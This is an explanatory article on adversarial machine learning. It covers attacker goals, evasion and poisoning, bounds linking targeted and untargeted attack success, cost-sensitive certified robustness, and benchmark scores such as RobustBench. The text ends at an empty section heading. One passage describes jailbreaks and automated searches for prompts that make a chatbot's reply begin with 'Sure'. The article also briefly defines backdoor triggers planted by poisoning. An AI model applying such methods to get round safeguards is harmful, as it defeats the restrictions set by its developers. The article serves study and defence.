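# Targeted and indiscriminate attacks on machine learning, and which of them research has measured

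## What an attacker can want from a machine-learning system

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 history of the field, recounts how it began with junk email in 2004, when researchers found that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam message past a simple learned filter and still leave it readable. The field grew much larger about ten years later, after Szegedy and others showed that neural networks trained to recognise objects would mislabel pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice.

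People attack machine-learning systems for different reasons, and the reason affects how hard the attack is and how much damage it does. For example, one spammer trying to get past a spam filter may need a particular advertisement to reach the inbox, while another has a hundred versions of an advertisement and needs only one of them to arrive. A saboteur wants the victim's real mail to go to the junk folder, and a fourth attacker wants the filter to stop working. An owner who tests the filter against one of these attackers may learn very little about the other three.

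### Classifiers and the ways to attack them

A mail filter is a classifier, a function f that takes an input x (here a message) and returns one label from a fixed list (here spam or good). Its makers train it by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its labels mostly match the correct labels y on a large set of examples. The filter can make two kinds of mistake. Security researchers call the malicious label "positive", so spam in the inbox is a false negative and good mail in the junk folder is a false positive.

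Attackers can interfere before or after training. Evasion means changing an input to a trained model so that the model gives the wrong output. A spammer, for example, might misspell incriminating words or add harmless ones. Poisoning means changing the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Many spam filters retrain on the mail they receive, so an outsider can poison them by sending mail. Some poisoning plants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase the attacker chose.

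Researchers who study evasion usually limit how far the attacker may change the input. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give the standard form. Pick a measure D of the distance between two inputs and a number ε, the perturbation budget. A changed input x′ is allowed only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε. For images a common choice of D is the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ distance), so that ε caps what may happen to each one. The assumption is that a small enough change leaves the true label as it was, which makes any new label a mistake. Within the budget, the attacker succeeds if

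- f(x′) ≠ y, in an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do;
- f(x′) = t, in a targeted attack, where the attacker chose the wrong label t in advance.

The distance between the original input and the altered one is a better measure for attacks on images than for attacks on email. Carlini and colleagues point out that in malware detection the size of the change may not matter, as long as the altered program still does its harm and gets past the detector. Spam can likewise look very strange, as long as people still buy what it advertises.

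Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients, which show how a slight change to each part of the input would shift the output, and so which changes are worth making. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and look at the results, but can still use a transfer attack, which is built on one model and then used unchanged on another. Carlini and colleagues want defenders to test under white-box conditions, on the old security principle that nobody should count on keeping a design secret.

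Most tests produce one of two numbers, robust accuracy or attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every attack tried within the budget. Testers can rarely search all the permitted changes, so a better attack may later lower the figure. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's stated goal, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the goal and which inputs the testers counted. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often require the model to have classified the original input correctly, while some count any changed input whose label differs from the original's, even if the model had already misclassified the original.

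### Influence, violation and specificity

Much of the vocabulary for attackers' goals comes from a group at Berkeley. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) described attacks along three axes, with network intrusion detection as the running example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) kept the axes and applied them to spam. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) extended them.

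Influence describes how the attacker acts on the system. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack targets the finished model by sending it crafted inputs or probing it for information. The two categories correspond roughly to poisoning and evasion.

The term "security violation" classifies attacks by the harm they do. An integrity attack gets something hostile past the classifier as a false negative, and an availability attack stops the system from doing its job. Definitions differ on how much has to go wrong for an attack to violate availability. "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" (2006) required so many errors, of both kinds, that the system became "effectively unusable". "The Security of Machine Learning" (2010) described denial of service, usually through false positives, and counted even the blocking of a single message. Huang and colleagues gave both descriptions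 and added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the filter's responses to infer confidential information used to train it.

Specificity describes which inputs the attacker cares about. It ranges from targeted attacks, which aim at one particular input or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, which aim at a very general class, such as "any false negative". All three papers treat specificity as a continuous spectrum. With mail, for example, an attacker could aim at one message, at the messages from one sender, to one company or about one product, or at all messages.

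The axes are independent, so they give at least eight classes of attack. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues also restated the scheme in terms of cost, perhaps its clearest version. This version assigns a cost to every label the classifier might give to every input. An integrity attack puts the defender's high costs on false negatives, and an availability attack puts them on false positives. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few inputs, while an indiscriminate one spreads it over many.

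The spammer with one advertisement is therefore mounting a targeted integrity attack, the spammer with a hundred versions an indiscriminate integrity attack, and the saboteur an indiscriminate availability attack. The 2010 paper describes a version of the first attack that works by poisoning. The spammer wants to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends innocent messages that use the same words in another order. A filter that looks only at single words cannot distinguish the advertisement from the innocent messages, so once it has learned to pass them, it will pass the advertisement too.

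Jamming the filter is a less obvious kind of availability attack. Barreno and colleagues observe that some filters process attached images to look for advertisements, which takes much longer than processing text. Someone who sent enough messages with images could delay the mail and perhaps block it. This case was hypothetical in 2010. They found few such attacks on learning components, and suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service and cannot influence training can find easier ways to do it.

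"Indiscriminate" covers two different goals. The spammer with a hundred versions needs only one success, whereas the saboteur needs many successes together. The 2006 paper includes both goals in its summary of attacks but doesn't give them separate names. In that summary, an indiscriminate integrity attack has to permit at least one intrusion, and an indiscriminate availability attack has to cause enough errors to make the learner unusable.

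A spammer's job is easier when any one of many messages will do. If each of a hundred disguised messages had an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one would arrive about 63% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because real variants tend to fail together. A reported attack success rate of 1% would therefore describe the chances of a spammer with one advertisement quite well, but badly understate those of a spammer with a hundred. A saboteur usually has to do more work to block all messages than to block a particular one, but can use a whole dictionary instead of guessing which words the chosen message will contain.

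Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that how specific an attack is affects how difficult it is. A targeted attack depends on how the model classifies one point or a few, so a small shift in the boundary between the classes can undo the attack. They speculated that adding some randomness to the boundary's placement would make a poisoner work harder to push it past the chosen point, though it would also raise the rate of ordinary errors.

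### How "targeted" came to mean a chosen output

None of these definitions of "targeted" mentions a chosen output. That sense belongs to deep learning, where a classifier may have ten labels or a thousand and it can matter a great deal which wrong one comes out. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, set out a ladder of four goals, illustrated with a network that reads handwritten digits:

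1. Confidence reduction: make the classifier less sure of its label, so that the class becomes ambiguous.
2. Misclassification: change the label to any class other than the original.
3. Targeted misclassification: produce some input that receives a chosen label. The attacker need not start from a real example, and a pattern of speckles that the network labels as a digit is enough.
4. Source/target misclassification: take a specific input, such as an existing picture of one digit, and make the network label it as another digit of the attacker's choice.

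They counted all four as attacks on integrity. Confidence reduction has had the least attention; according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the literature on adversarial examples had not explored it. Yet it can be enough for a spammer. SpamBayes, a statistical filter that the Berkeley group studied, scores each message and uses two thresholds to label it spam, unsure or good. A spam message whose label changes from "spam" to "unsure" reaches the reader. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, gives the similar example of an intrusion detector that raises an alarm only above a certain level of confidence.

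By 2019, Carlini and colleagues were using "source-target" and "targeted" interchangeably for an attack that moves examples from a source class into a target class the attacker chooses. This is now the usual meaning in work on evasion.

So the same word had come to describe two choices, one of inputs and one of outputs. Biggio and Roli distinguished the two. They kept "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the choice of inputs, which they called "attack specificity". They used "error specificity" for the choice of outputs, where an error could be specific (one chosen wrong class) or generic (any wrong class).

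A filter with more folders shows why both are necessary. Suppose a company's mail sorter files each message under orders, complaints, personal or junk. A competitor who wants tomorrow's big order to land in junk has fixed both the input and the output. If the competitor would settle for any folder that the sales staff don't read, only the input is fixed. An advertiser who wants any one of a hundred flyers to land under orders has fixed only the output. A vandal who wants any mail misfiled in any wrong folder has fixed neither. Under the 2006 definition, the competitor's attack is targeted in both versions and the advertiser's is not. In the deep-learning sense, the advertiser's attack is targeted, and the competitor's is targeted only if the order has to land in junk.

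Biggio and Roli also wrote the two kinds of error as optimisation problems. Let fᵢ(x) be the score that the classifier gives to label i. For a generic error the attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

max over l ≠ y of f_l(x′), minus f_y(x′),

which is the lead of the best wrong label over the true one. For a specific error the attacker maximises

f_t(x′), minus max over l ≠ t of f_l(x′),

which is the lead of the chosen label t over all its rivals. In both problems x′ has to stay within a maximum distance of x, and each of its values within a permitted range. Their illustration has three classes. The generic attack moves the input across the boundary of the nearest wrong class, and the specific attack moves it towards whichever class the attacker picked, even though another one is closer.

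Even they did not entirely avoid the old confusion. They explain in a footnote that they don't use "indiscriminate" for generic errors because the word already had another meaning. But their illustration, taken from one of their earlier papers, still has panels headed "Targeted evasion" and "Indiscriminate evasion".

### When there are only two outputs

The Berkeley group had no term for chosen outputs, probably because its classifiers had only two outputs. A two-label spam filter can misclassify a spam message only as good, so the conditions f(x′) ≠ spam and f(x′) = good are equivalent, and both of Biggio and Roli's expressions reduce to f_good(x′) − f_spam(x′). For a given input to such a filter, targeted and untargeted attacks are therefore the same.

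Barreno and colleagues deliberately restricted their 2010 analysis to two classes because extending the analysis of errors to more is not straightforward, and because most systems make a single basic distinction. SpamBayes is an example, even though it has a third label, "unsure". In principle that label separates the two kinds of attack, since spam can end up as "unsure" or as "good". In practice the user sees messages with either label, so the spammer may not care which one its message gets.

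In a two-class system such as a spam filter, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same for any single input, but their success rates can differ across a test set. Suppose a tester attacks the filter with 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 good ones, and flips the label on 50 of the spam messages and 950 of the good ones. The untargeted success rate is 50%. But a spammer, who wants spam to pass as good, succeeds 5% of the time, and a saboteur, who wants good messages marked as spam, succeeds 95% of the time. The 50% figure describes neither attacker. Carlini and colleagues point to this sort of asymmetry in malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign, and not about the reverse.

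The table places the mail filter's attackers on both axes of specificity. It includes one more, who wants to lose a single good message.

| What the attacker wants | Which inputs | Which wrong output | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen spam message let through | Chosen (targeted in the 2006 sense) | "Good", the only wrong label available | Integrity |
| Any spam let through | Indiscriminate; one success is enough | "Good", the only wrong label available | Integrity |
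| All good mail lost | Indiscriminate; needs many successes | "Spam", the only wrong label available | Availability |
| One chosen good message lost | Chosen (targeted in the 2006 sense) | "Spam", the only wrong label available | Depends on the definition |
| Filter stalled | Indiscriminate, or aimed at one inbox | None; every label may be correct | Availability |

Barreno and colleagues (2010) class the loss of one chosen message as an availability attack because it is a false positive. Biggio and Roli instead class misclassifications as integrity violations if they leave normal operation intact, and as availability violations if they compromise it. By their definition, a filter that loses one message but otherwise works perfectly has suffered an integrity violation. Their distinction seems more useful, because the victim of a single lost message goes on trusting the filter and may never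 find out, whereas someone whose good mail is all vanishing will notice and switch the filter off.

The stalled filter is awkward in another way, because it involves no wrong label. In *SoK*, Papernot and colleagues argue that availability makes sense only for the whole system around a model. They also found that attacks on integrity and on availability often use similar methods. In one of their examples, an image makes a self-driving car stop at once. This looks like an integrity attack, because the attacker has obtained a particular output, but it also harms availability by blocking the highway.

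### The NIST categories

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy intended to give the field a common language. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attackers' objectives under four headings:

- Availability breakdown: disrupting other people's timely and reliable access to the system.
- Integrity violation: forcing the system to perform against its purpose and to produce outputs that suit the attacker.
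- Privacy compromise: extracting restricted information about the training data or about the model itself.
- Misuse enablement: getting round the technical restrictions that an owner has placed on what the system may be used for. This heading applies to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like.

Evasion comes under integrity, whether or not the attacker chose the wrong class, though the fit is slightly loose when the attacker wants any error rather than a particular output. Poisoning that degrades the model on all inputs comes under availability. An untargeted attack can therefore belong under either heading, depending on the extent of the damage and not on whether anyone chose the label. One disguised message that receives a wrong label is an integrity violation, while training data that ruins the filter's labels on messages in general is an availability breakdown.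 Stalling the filter is what Vassilev and colleagues call an energy-latency attack, which requires only the ability to query the model.

The taxonomy still uses "targeted" in two senses. In the pages on evasion, an attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the class that the altered input will receive. In the pages on poisoning, a targeted attack changes the model's predictions on a small number of chosen samples, which is the Berkeley sense from 2006.

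An attacker can compromise privacy without causing a wrong output, so error specificity does not apply. Attack specificity still applies, because the attacker may want to know whether one particular person's record was in the training data, or may be satisfied with any record.

Misuse enablement is harder to classify as targeted or indiscriminate. The typical case is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Thousands of differently worded replies would serve the attacker, but most chatbot errors, such as gibberish or a false date, would be useless, so the goal is neither one exact output nor any wrong output. Attackers who search for such prompts automatically often use a specific output as a stand-in for this goal. Vassilev and colleagues describe searches for text that makes the reply begin with a word like "Sure", on the theory that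 a model that starts by agreeing may well go on to help. Such a search is targeted in the strict sense because its output is chosen in advance, although the attacker's actual goal is much broader.

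## What resistance to one goal proves about another

Researchers seldom test a classifier against every goal an attacker might have, so the people who rely on it have to guess how well it would resist the rest. If no change within the perturbation budget can make the classifier give a wrong label, then none can make it give one particular wrong label. But a classifier that resists attacks aimed at one particular label may still be highly vulnerable to attacks that accept any wrong label.

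### The nearest wrong label

Write the changed input as x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, and suppose the model correctly labels x as y. As before, an untargeted attack needs f(x + δ) ≠ y and a targeted one f(x + δ) = t. Let d_t be the size of the smallest δ that produces the label t. Every wrong label is one of the possible targets, so the smallest change that produces any wrong label has size

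d = min over t ≠ y of d_t.

An untargeted attacker can head for whichever wrong label is closest, while a targeted attacker may have to go further.

The distances are easy to compute for a linear classifier. It gives each label k a score z_k = w_k·x + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights and b_k a constant, and it outputs the label with the highest score. At the start, y leads t by z_y − z_t. Adding δ changes that lead by (w_y − w_t)·δ. The attacker closes the gap fastest by moving directly against the vector w_y − w_t, and each unit of distance in that direction takes ‖w_y − w_t‖ off the lead. Label t therefore draws level with y at a distance of

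(z_y − z_t) / ‖w_y − w_t‖.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that the untargeted distance, measured in a straight line (ℓ2), is the smallest of these ratios. If the budget instead caps the change to each pixel (ℓ∞), the sum of the absolute weight differences replaces the length in the denominator.

Suppose the correct label scores 5.0, three wrong labels, A, B and C, score 4.2, 2.0 and −1.0, and ‖w_y − w_t‖ is 1 for A, 2 for B and 2 for C. The distances are then 0.8/1 = 0.8, 3.0/2 = 1.5 and 6.0/2 = 3.0. With a budget of 1.0, an attacker can reach A but not B or C, so an untargeted attack succeeds but two of the three targeted attacks fail. An owner who tested the classifier only against attacks targeting B and C would find no successful attack at that budget.

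The label with the second-highest score is not always the nearest. If A's weights differed from the correct label's by only 0.5, A would be 1.6 away and B would be closer.

The formula gives the distance at which t's score equals y's, but by then a third label may score higher than both. For example, if the weight differences for A and B pointed in the same direction, an attacker who moved 1.5 towards B would get A, and would have to go on to 2.2 to get B. The ratio is therefore only a lower limit on the distance to a particular target, though it is exact for an untargeted attack, because no label overtakes y before the nearest one does.

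A similar lower limit applies to neural networks, although they are not linear. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaces ‖w_y − w_t‖ with the fastest rate at which the lead of the correct label y over a wrong label t can change near x. Dividing the lead by that rate gives a distance within which t cannot overtake y. No untargeted attack can succeed within the smallest such distance over all the wrong labels. The exact rate is hard to compute for a large network, so Weng and colleagues estimate it from gradients at sampled points, which makes their score, CLEVER, an estimate and not a guarantee. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) computes the untargeted CLEVER score as the smallest of the targeted ones.

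### From distances to success rates

Similar reasoning links the success rates that researchers report. Take a classifier with K labels, a set of inputs that it labels correctly, and an ideal attack, meaning one that finds a successful change whenever the budget permits any. Let U be the share of inputs on which the untargeted attack succeeds. Let T be the success rate of a targeted attack averaged over all K − 1 wrong labels, which is also the expected rate if the tester picks targets at random. An input with r wrong labels within reach contributes r/(K − 1) to the targeted average, and contributes 1 to the untargeted count if r is at least 1. It follows that

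T ≤ U ≤ (K − 1) × T.

With two labels, the lower and upper limits on the untargeted success rate are the same, but with many labels they are very far apart. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing classifiers, has 1,000 labels. If attacks with random targets succeed 0.1% of the time, the untargeted success rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9%. It is 99.9% if 99.9% of the images can each be pushed to exactly one wrong label, and 0.1% if one image in a thousand can be pushed to all 999 wrong labels and the rest to none.

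Success against one fixed target can never exceed U either, but it can be zero however large U is.

Results from actual attacks can contradict these rules because attacks sometimes miss changes that would fool the model. Carlini and colleagues warn that although an untargeted attack is easier in theory, aiming at each wrong label in turn sometimes works better, and some attack algorithms do this. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct label, whereas targeted attacks raise its confidence in another, so the two searches can find different changes. If a tester finds more targeted than untargeted successes on the same inputs with the same budget, the untargeted attack was too weak.

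### Some target, a random target, this target or every target

A "targeted success rate" can measure several different things, depending on how the testers chose the target. The table shows four of them for the linear example, assuming that the three weight differences are at right angles to one another, so that no third label prevents an attack from reaching its target.

| Budget | Can the attacker get some wrong label? | Chance of getting a random one | Can the attacker get B? | Can the attacker get every wrong label? |
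|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 0 | No | No |
| 1.0 | Yes | 1 in 3 | No | No |
| 2.0 | Yes | 2 in 3 | Yes | No |
| 3.5 | Yes | 3 in 3 | Yes | Yes |

An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes some wrong label, no matter which. A competitor who needs an order to land in the junk folder has to cause one specific label. An attacker who wants to steer the system at will, as in some later tests of language models, has to be able to cause every wrong label.

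In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner set aside untargeted attacks as "strictly less powerful" and reported three kinds of targeted result. They chose a wrong label at random for the average case. They also attacked every wrong label and reported the easiest as the best case and the hardest as the worst case. With an ideal attack, the best case is the same as an untargeted attack, so they were in effect still measuring untargeted attacks. They also note that the best case needs no change to an input the model already gets wrong, which would be a fifth of the inputs for a model with 80% accuracy.

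Trying all 999 wrong labels on ImageNet takes a lot of computing, so researchers sampled 100 of them. If an attack can reach only one wrong label, a sample of 100 will miss it about nine times in ten.

### What each result can prove

A classifier that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones, whatever the target. Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, proved a version of this that allows for occasional errors. If a classifier still recognises pictures of pandas at least 95% of the time, however an attacker alters them within a set limit, no alteration within that limit can make it call them gibbons more than 5% of the time. This also protects against a saboteur who needs many wrong labels, provided they use evasion and stay within the limit. It doesn't protect against someone who stalls the system without changing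 any label.

Targeted attacks are harder to carry out than untargeted ones, so they are easier to defend against. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave this difficulty as their reason for using randomly chosen targets when they tried to break ImageNet defences. A high success rate on random targets is strong evidence against a defence, but a low rate is only weak evidence for it, because untargeted attacks may still succeed.

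A successful untargeted attack doesn't show that an attacker can make the model output a chosen label. ImageNet has labels for over a hundred breeds of dog, so an attack that changes a husky's label to malamute counts as a success, even though it would be useless to an attacker who wanted the label "fire engine". *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) notes that many studies of transfer attacks report untargeted success without checking which labels the altered images received. On ImageNet, targeted transfer attacks succeed far less often than untargeted ones.

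A guarantee that an attacker cannot force one particular wrong label can still be useful. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that it does not cover any other wrong label, but is a looser condition and so more practical to check when resources are limited.

### Mistakes with different costs

Most owners worry about several mistakes, some more than others. They can write this down as a cost matrix, with a row for each true label and a column for each label the model might give. The entry C_jk is the harm to the owner if an attacker gets an input of class j labelled as k. The diagonal is zero because correct labels do no harm. If all the other entries are equal, all mistakes are equally bad, which is the untargeted case. If only one entry is above zero, the matrix describes a single source class and a single target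 class.

Many attackers fall in between. For a competitor who wants the company mail sorter to put orders in any other folder, the matrix assigns a cost to every error in the "orders" row. For a prankster who wants to flood the orders folder with mail of every kind, it assigns a cost to every error in the "orders" column. For an advertiser with junk to promote, only the entry where the junk row meets the orders column needs a cost. The matrix treats all inputs of a class alike, so it cannot give tomorrow's big order a cost of its own, as the Berkeley group's 2010 cost scheme could.

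Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, argue that training a network to resist every mistake wastes much of its capacity on mistakes that don't matter. They adapted a method by Wong and Kolter that proves resistance instead of testing it with attacks. For each input and each wrong label, the method computes a guaranteed minimum for the correct label's lead over the wrong one, whatever change the attacker makes within the budget. To make this feasible, it replaces the set of outputs the attacker could cause with a larger and simpler set. A minimum above zero proves that the attacker can't cause that mistake, but one below zero is inconclusive, because the larger set can make the minimum too low.

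Zhang and Evans certify an input if the method rules out every wrong label rated harmful. They train with the usual loss plus a penalty that grows as the correct label's guaranteed lead over a harmful label shrinks. The penalty is larger for mistakes rated more harmful and ignores those rated harmless.

They tried this on two small image collections with ten classes each, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). No pixel could change by more than 0.2 on MNIST or 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of inputs they could not certify.

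| Costly mistake | Network trained against all mistakes | Network trained against this one |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: a 4 read as a 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: any other digit read as a 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST: an 8 read as anything else | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST: any mistake on an even digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| CIFAR-10: a frog labelled as a bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: a dog labelled as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% |

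The middle column shows that even for one network, the result depends heavily on which mistakes count. Zhang and Evans could not certify 13.80% of all the digits against every mistake, but the figure was only 2.23% when only false 1s counted. Training against false 1s cut the number of uncertified images from 198 to 12, out of 8,865. The gains were smaller when more mistakes counted. Training reduced the number of uncertified images by about 90% for the single pair of 4 and 9, but by under 30% for all mistakes on even digits. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed on MNIST and improved on CIFAR-10, though the CIFAR-10 networks still mislabelled at least about a quarter of the unaltered photographs.

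Zhang and Evans also tried graded costs, loosely based on the aims of a cheque forger. They set the cost of turning a digit into a larger one at the square of the difference, so reading a 1 as a 9 has a cost of 64 and reading an 8 as a 9 has a cost of 1. For each input, they added up the costs of all the wrong labels they could not rule out. Training reduced the average sum from 2.245 to 0.947. The sum can exceed the harm from any single attack, because each attack produces only one label.

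They concede that neither collection has an obvious cost matrix of its own, and that their method works only for toy models.

### A method for larger networks

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, used a technique that copes with larger networks. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the input can shift the frequencies of the labels only so far, and this gives a radius within which the winner cannot change. If the correct label comes up with probability p and a rival with probability q, the rival cannot win within a radius of

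(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For untargeted robustness, the rival that matters is the most common wrong label. For cost-sensitive robustness it is the most common costly one, and for a single target it is the target. Xin and colleagues prove that the radius for a single target is at least as large as the radius for a group of costly labels that includes it, which in turn is at least as large as the untargeted radius.

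Suppose σ is 0.5, the correct label comes up 70% of the time, the leading wrong label 20% and the label the owner fears 2%. The untargeted radius is about 0.34 and the radius for the feared label about 0.64. If the attacker's budget is 0.5, the owner can rule out the feared mistake but not every mistake. Xin and colleagues have to estimate the probabilities from samples, so their certificates hold with a stated confidence.

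They also trained networks to enlarge the radius where mistakes are costly. With a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, these networks certified 92.4% of the relevant images against a single costly mistake. The best network trained for overall robustness reached 58.0%, and the best one that gave sensitive examples more weight reached 80.4%. When every mistake on one class was costly, the three results were 54.8%, 27.3% and 53.5% respectively, so reweighting alone achieved most of the gain over training for overall robustness.

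In a direct comparison on one serious mistake involving pictures of cats, Zhang and Evans's method had a certified robustness of 92.4%, close to the newer method's 93.5%. But its overall accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 80.9% for the newer method.

Xin and colleagues then used HAM10k, a set of photographs of skin lesions, and weighted the error of calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse. Certified robustness against that error rose to 34.4%, from at most 21.7% with the other methods. However, the new network was still not a good diagnostic tool, because it recognised only 41.3% of the malignant lesions even with no attacker involved.

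### When nobody knows the costs

A defender may not know what costs to put in the matrix. Missing a malignant tumour is clearly worse than raising a false alarm, but Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, ask whether it is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse. Their experiment used largely arbitrary costs. They marked 100 random ImageNet classes as sensitive, set the cost of mistaking a sensitive class for an ordinary one at 200, and gave other mistakes costs between 1 and 5.

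They then attacked a network already trained against such attacks, with full access to it. Attacks aimed at random labels cut its accuracy from 68.3% to 57.0% and raised the average cost from 6.47 to 8.44. Aiming at the highest-cost label instead produced almost the same average cost, 8.45. A third attack tried to raise the cost of even the defender's safest guess. It left accuracy at 60.1%, so it looks like the weakest of the three by that measure, but it raised the average cost to 13.94.

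The defender could reduce the damage by choosing the label with the lowest expected cost instead of the most likely one. This reduced the average cost under the third attack to 3.50, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 61.2%. Hartnett and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the cost matrix, and they point out that a real attacker might not.

The objection is most serious when a method needs exact costs. With a matrix of zeros and ones, like most of those that Zhang and Evans used, the defender only has to say which mistakes matter. But a zero in the wrong place is dangerous, because training ignores that mistake and the certificate does not cover it. The defender's losses may also be a poor guide to what the attacker wants. A defender who can't predict the attacker's aim would be safer treating all mistakes as equally harmful, although robustness against every mistake is the hardest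 kind to achieve.

Testers can leave the choice to readers by publishing a separate success rate for every pair of true and wrong labels, as Zhang and Evans did for the digits. Readers can then weight each error by how much it matters to them. This is practical with ten labels (90 pairs) but much less so with 1,000 (999,000 pairs). Even a complete table would not determine the untargeted success rate, because attacks may be able to push the same input to several wrong labels. If attacks on one class succeed 5% of the time for each of nine wrong labels, the untargeted rate for that class could be anywhere from 5% to 45%, depending on how much the successes overlap.

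## Which goals benchmarks and papers reported

Few researchers publish a success rate for every pair of labels. RobustBench, a widely used benchmark for image classifiers with defences against evasion, gives each model one main score, which treats all wrong labels alike. This fits the common claim that the field has mostly measured untargeted robustness. Published protocols are good evidence about benchmarks, because a protocol has to define what counts as a failure, but they are weaker evidence about research papers in general, because researchers have chosen a variety of goals.

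### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard. Its founders wanted to track real progress in a field that had more than 3,000 papers but little certainty about which defences worked. They began with ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions, because researchers had studied these settings most. Common corruptions are ordinary image damage, such as blur, so that part of the benchmark has no attacker whose goal could be classified.

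In the other parts, testers run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods, and report the model's robust accuracy. Any wrong label counts against the model, so the score measures untargeted robustness.

Some of the attacks used to compute the scores target particular labels. For several models, the lowest known accuracy comes from adding MultiTargeted, an attack that targets one wrong label after another. Adding it lowers the score by at most 0.13 percentage points. The score is still untargeted, because testers don't record which label the attack reached.

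According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), the RobustBench results that researchers report most often are for CIFAR-10, with an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255. In April 2026 the top model on that test labelled 93.68% of the 10,000 test images correctly before the attacks and 73.71% after them, which is its robust accuracy. A network trained on attacked images, which Madry and colleagues published in 2018, ranked 79th with a robust accuracy of 44.04%. An ordinary network with no defence scored zero.

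The table compares RobustBench with an earlier benchmark from *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which tested both goals. The RobustBench averages come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compiled the results of 186 defended models. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Benchmark | What the attacker needs | Images | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
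|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | Any wrong label | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Best 73.71%; average of 98 models 53.44% |
| RobustBench | Any wrong label | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Average of 20 models 76.36% |
| RobustBench | Any wrong label | CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Average of 38 models 32.12% |
| RobustBench | Any wrong label | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Average of 30 models 46.69% |
| Dong and colleagues | Any wrong label | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Best of 8 models 55.8%, under the attack that hurt it most |
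| Dong and colleagues | One random wrong label | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Curves only |
| Dong and colleagues | Any wrong label, and separately one random wrong label | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 16/255 | Curves only |

Even as measures of untargeted robustness, these scores can be too high. MeanSparse, a defence added to an already robust model, had an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowered this to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest known figure and puts MeanSparse second, whereas Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figure and calls it the most robust. Another model's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added attacks built on the network it was derived from. Shortcuts in testing can also raise scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its figures were about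 half a point above the leaderboard's.

### What an untargeted score implies about a chosen label

With the rule T ≤ U ≤ (K − 1) × T, a RobustBench score gives only a range for the success rate with random targets. The attacks changed the labels of 1,997 of the 9,368 images that the top CIFAR-10 model had labelled correctly, an untargeted success rate (U) of 21.3%. If they found every vulnerable image, the success rate for random targets (T) is between 2.4% and 21.3%.

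The range is far wider on ImageNet. The average defended model there labels 73.12% of images correctly before the attacks and 46.69% after them. A model with those figures would have an untargeted success rate of about 36%, and its success rate for random targets could be anywhere from 0.04% to 36%. An owner who fears one particular mistake learns little from the score beyond the fact that the average risk over all targets is at most 36%. That average doesn't limit the risk for a particular class of image, since the vulnerable images may all belong to one class.

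### A benchmark that tested both goals

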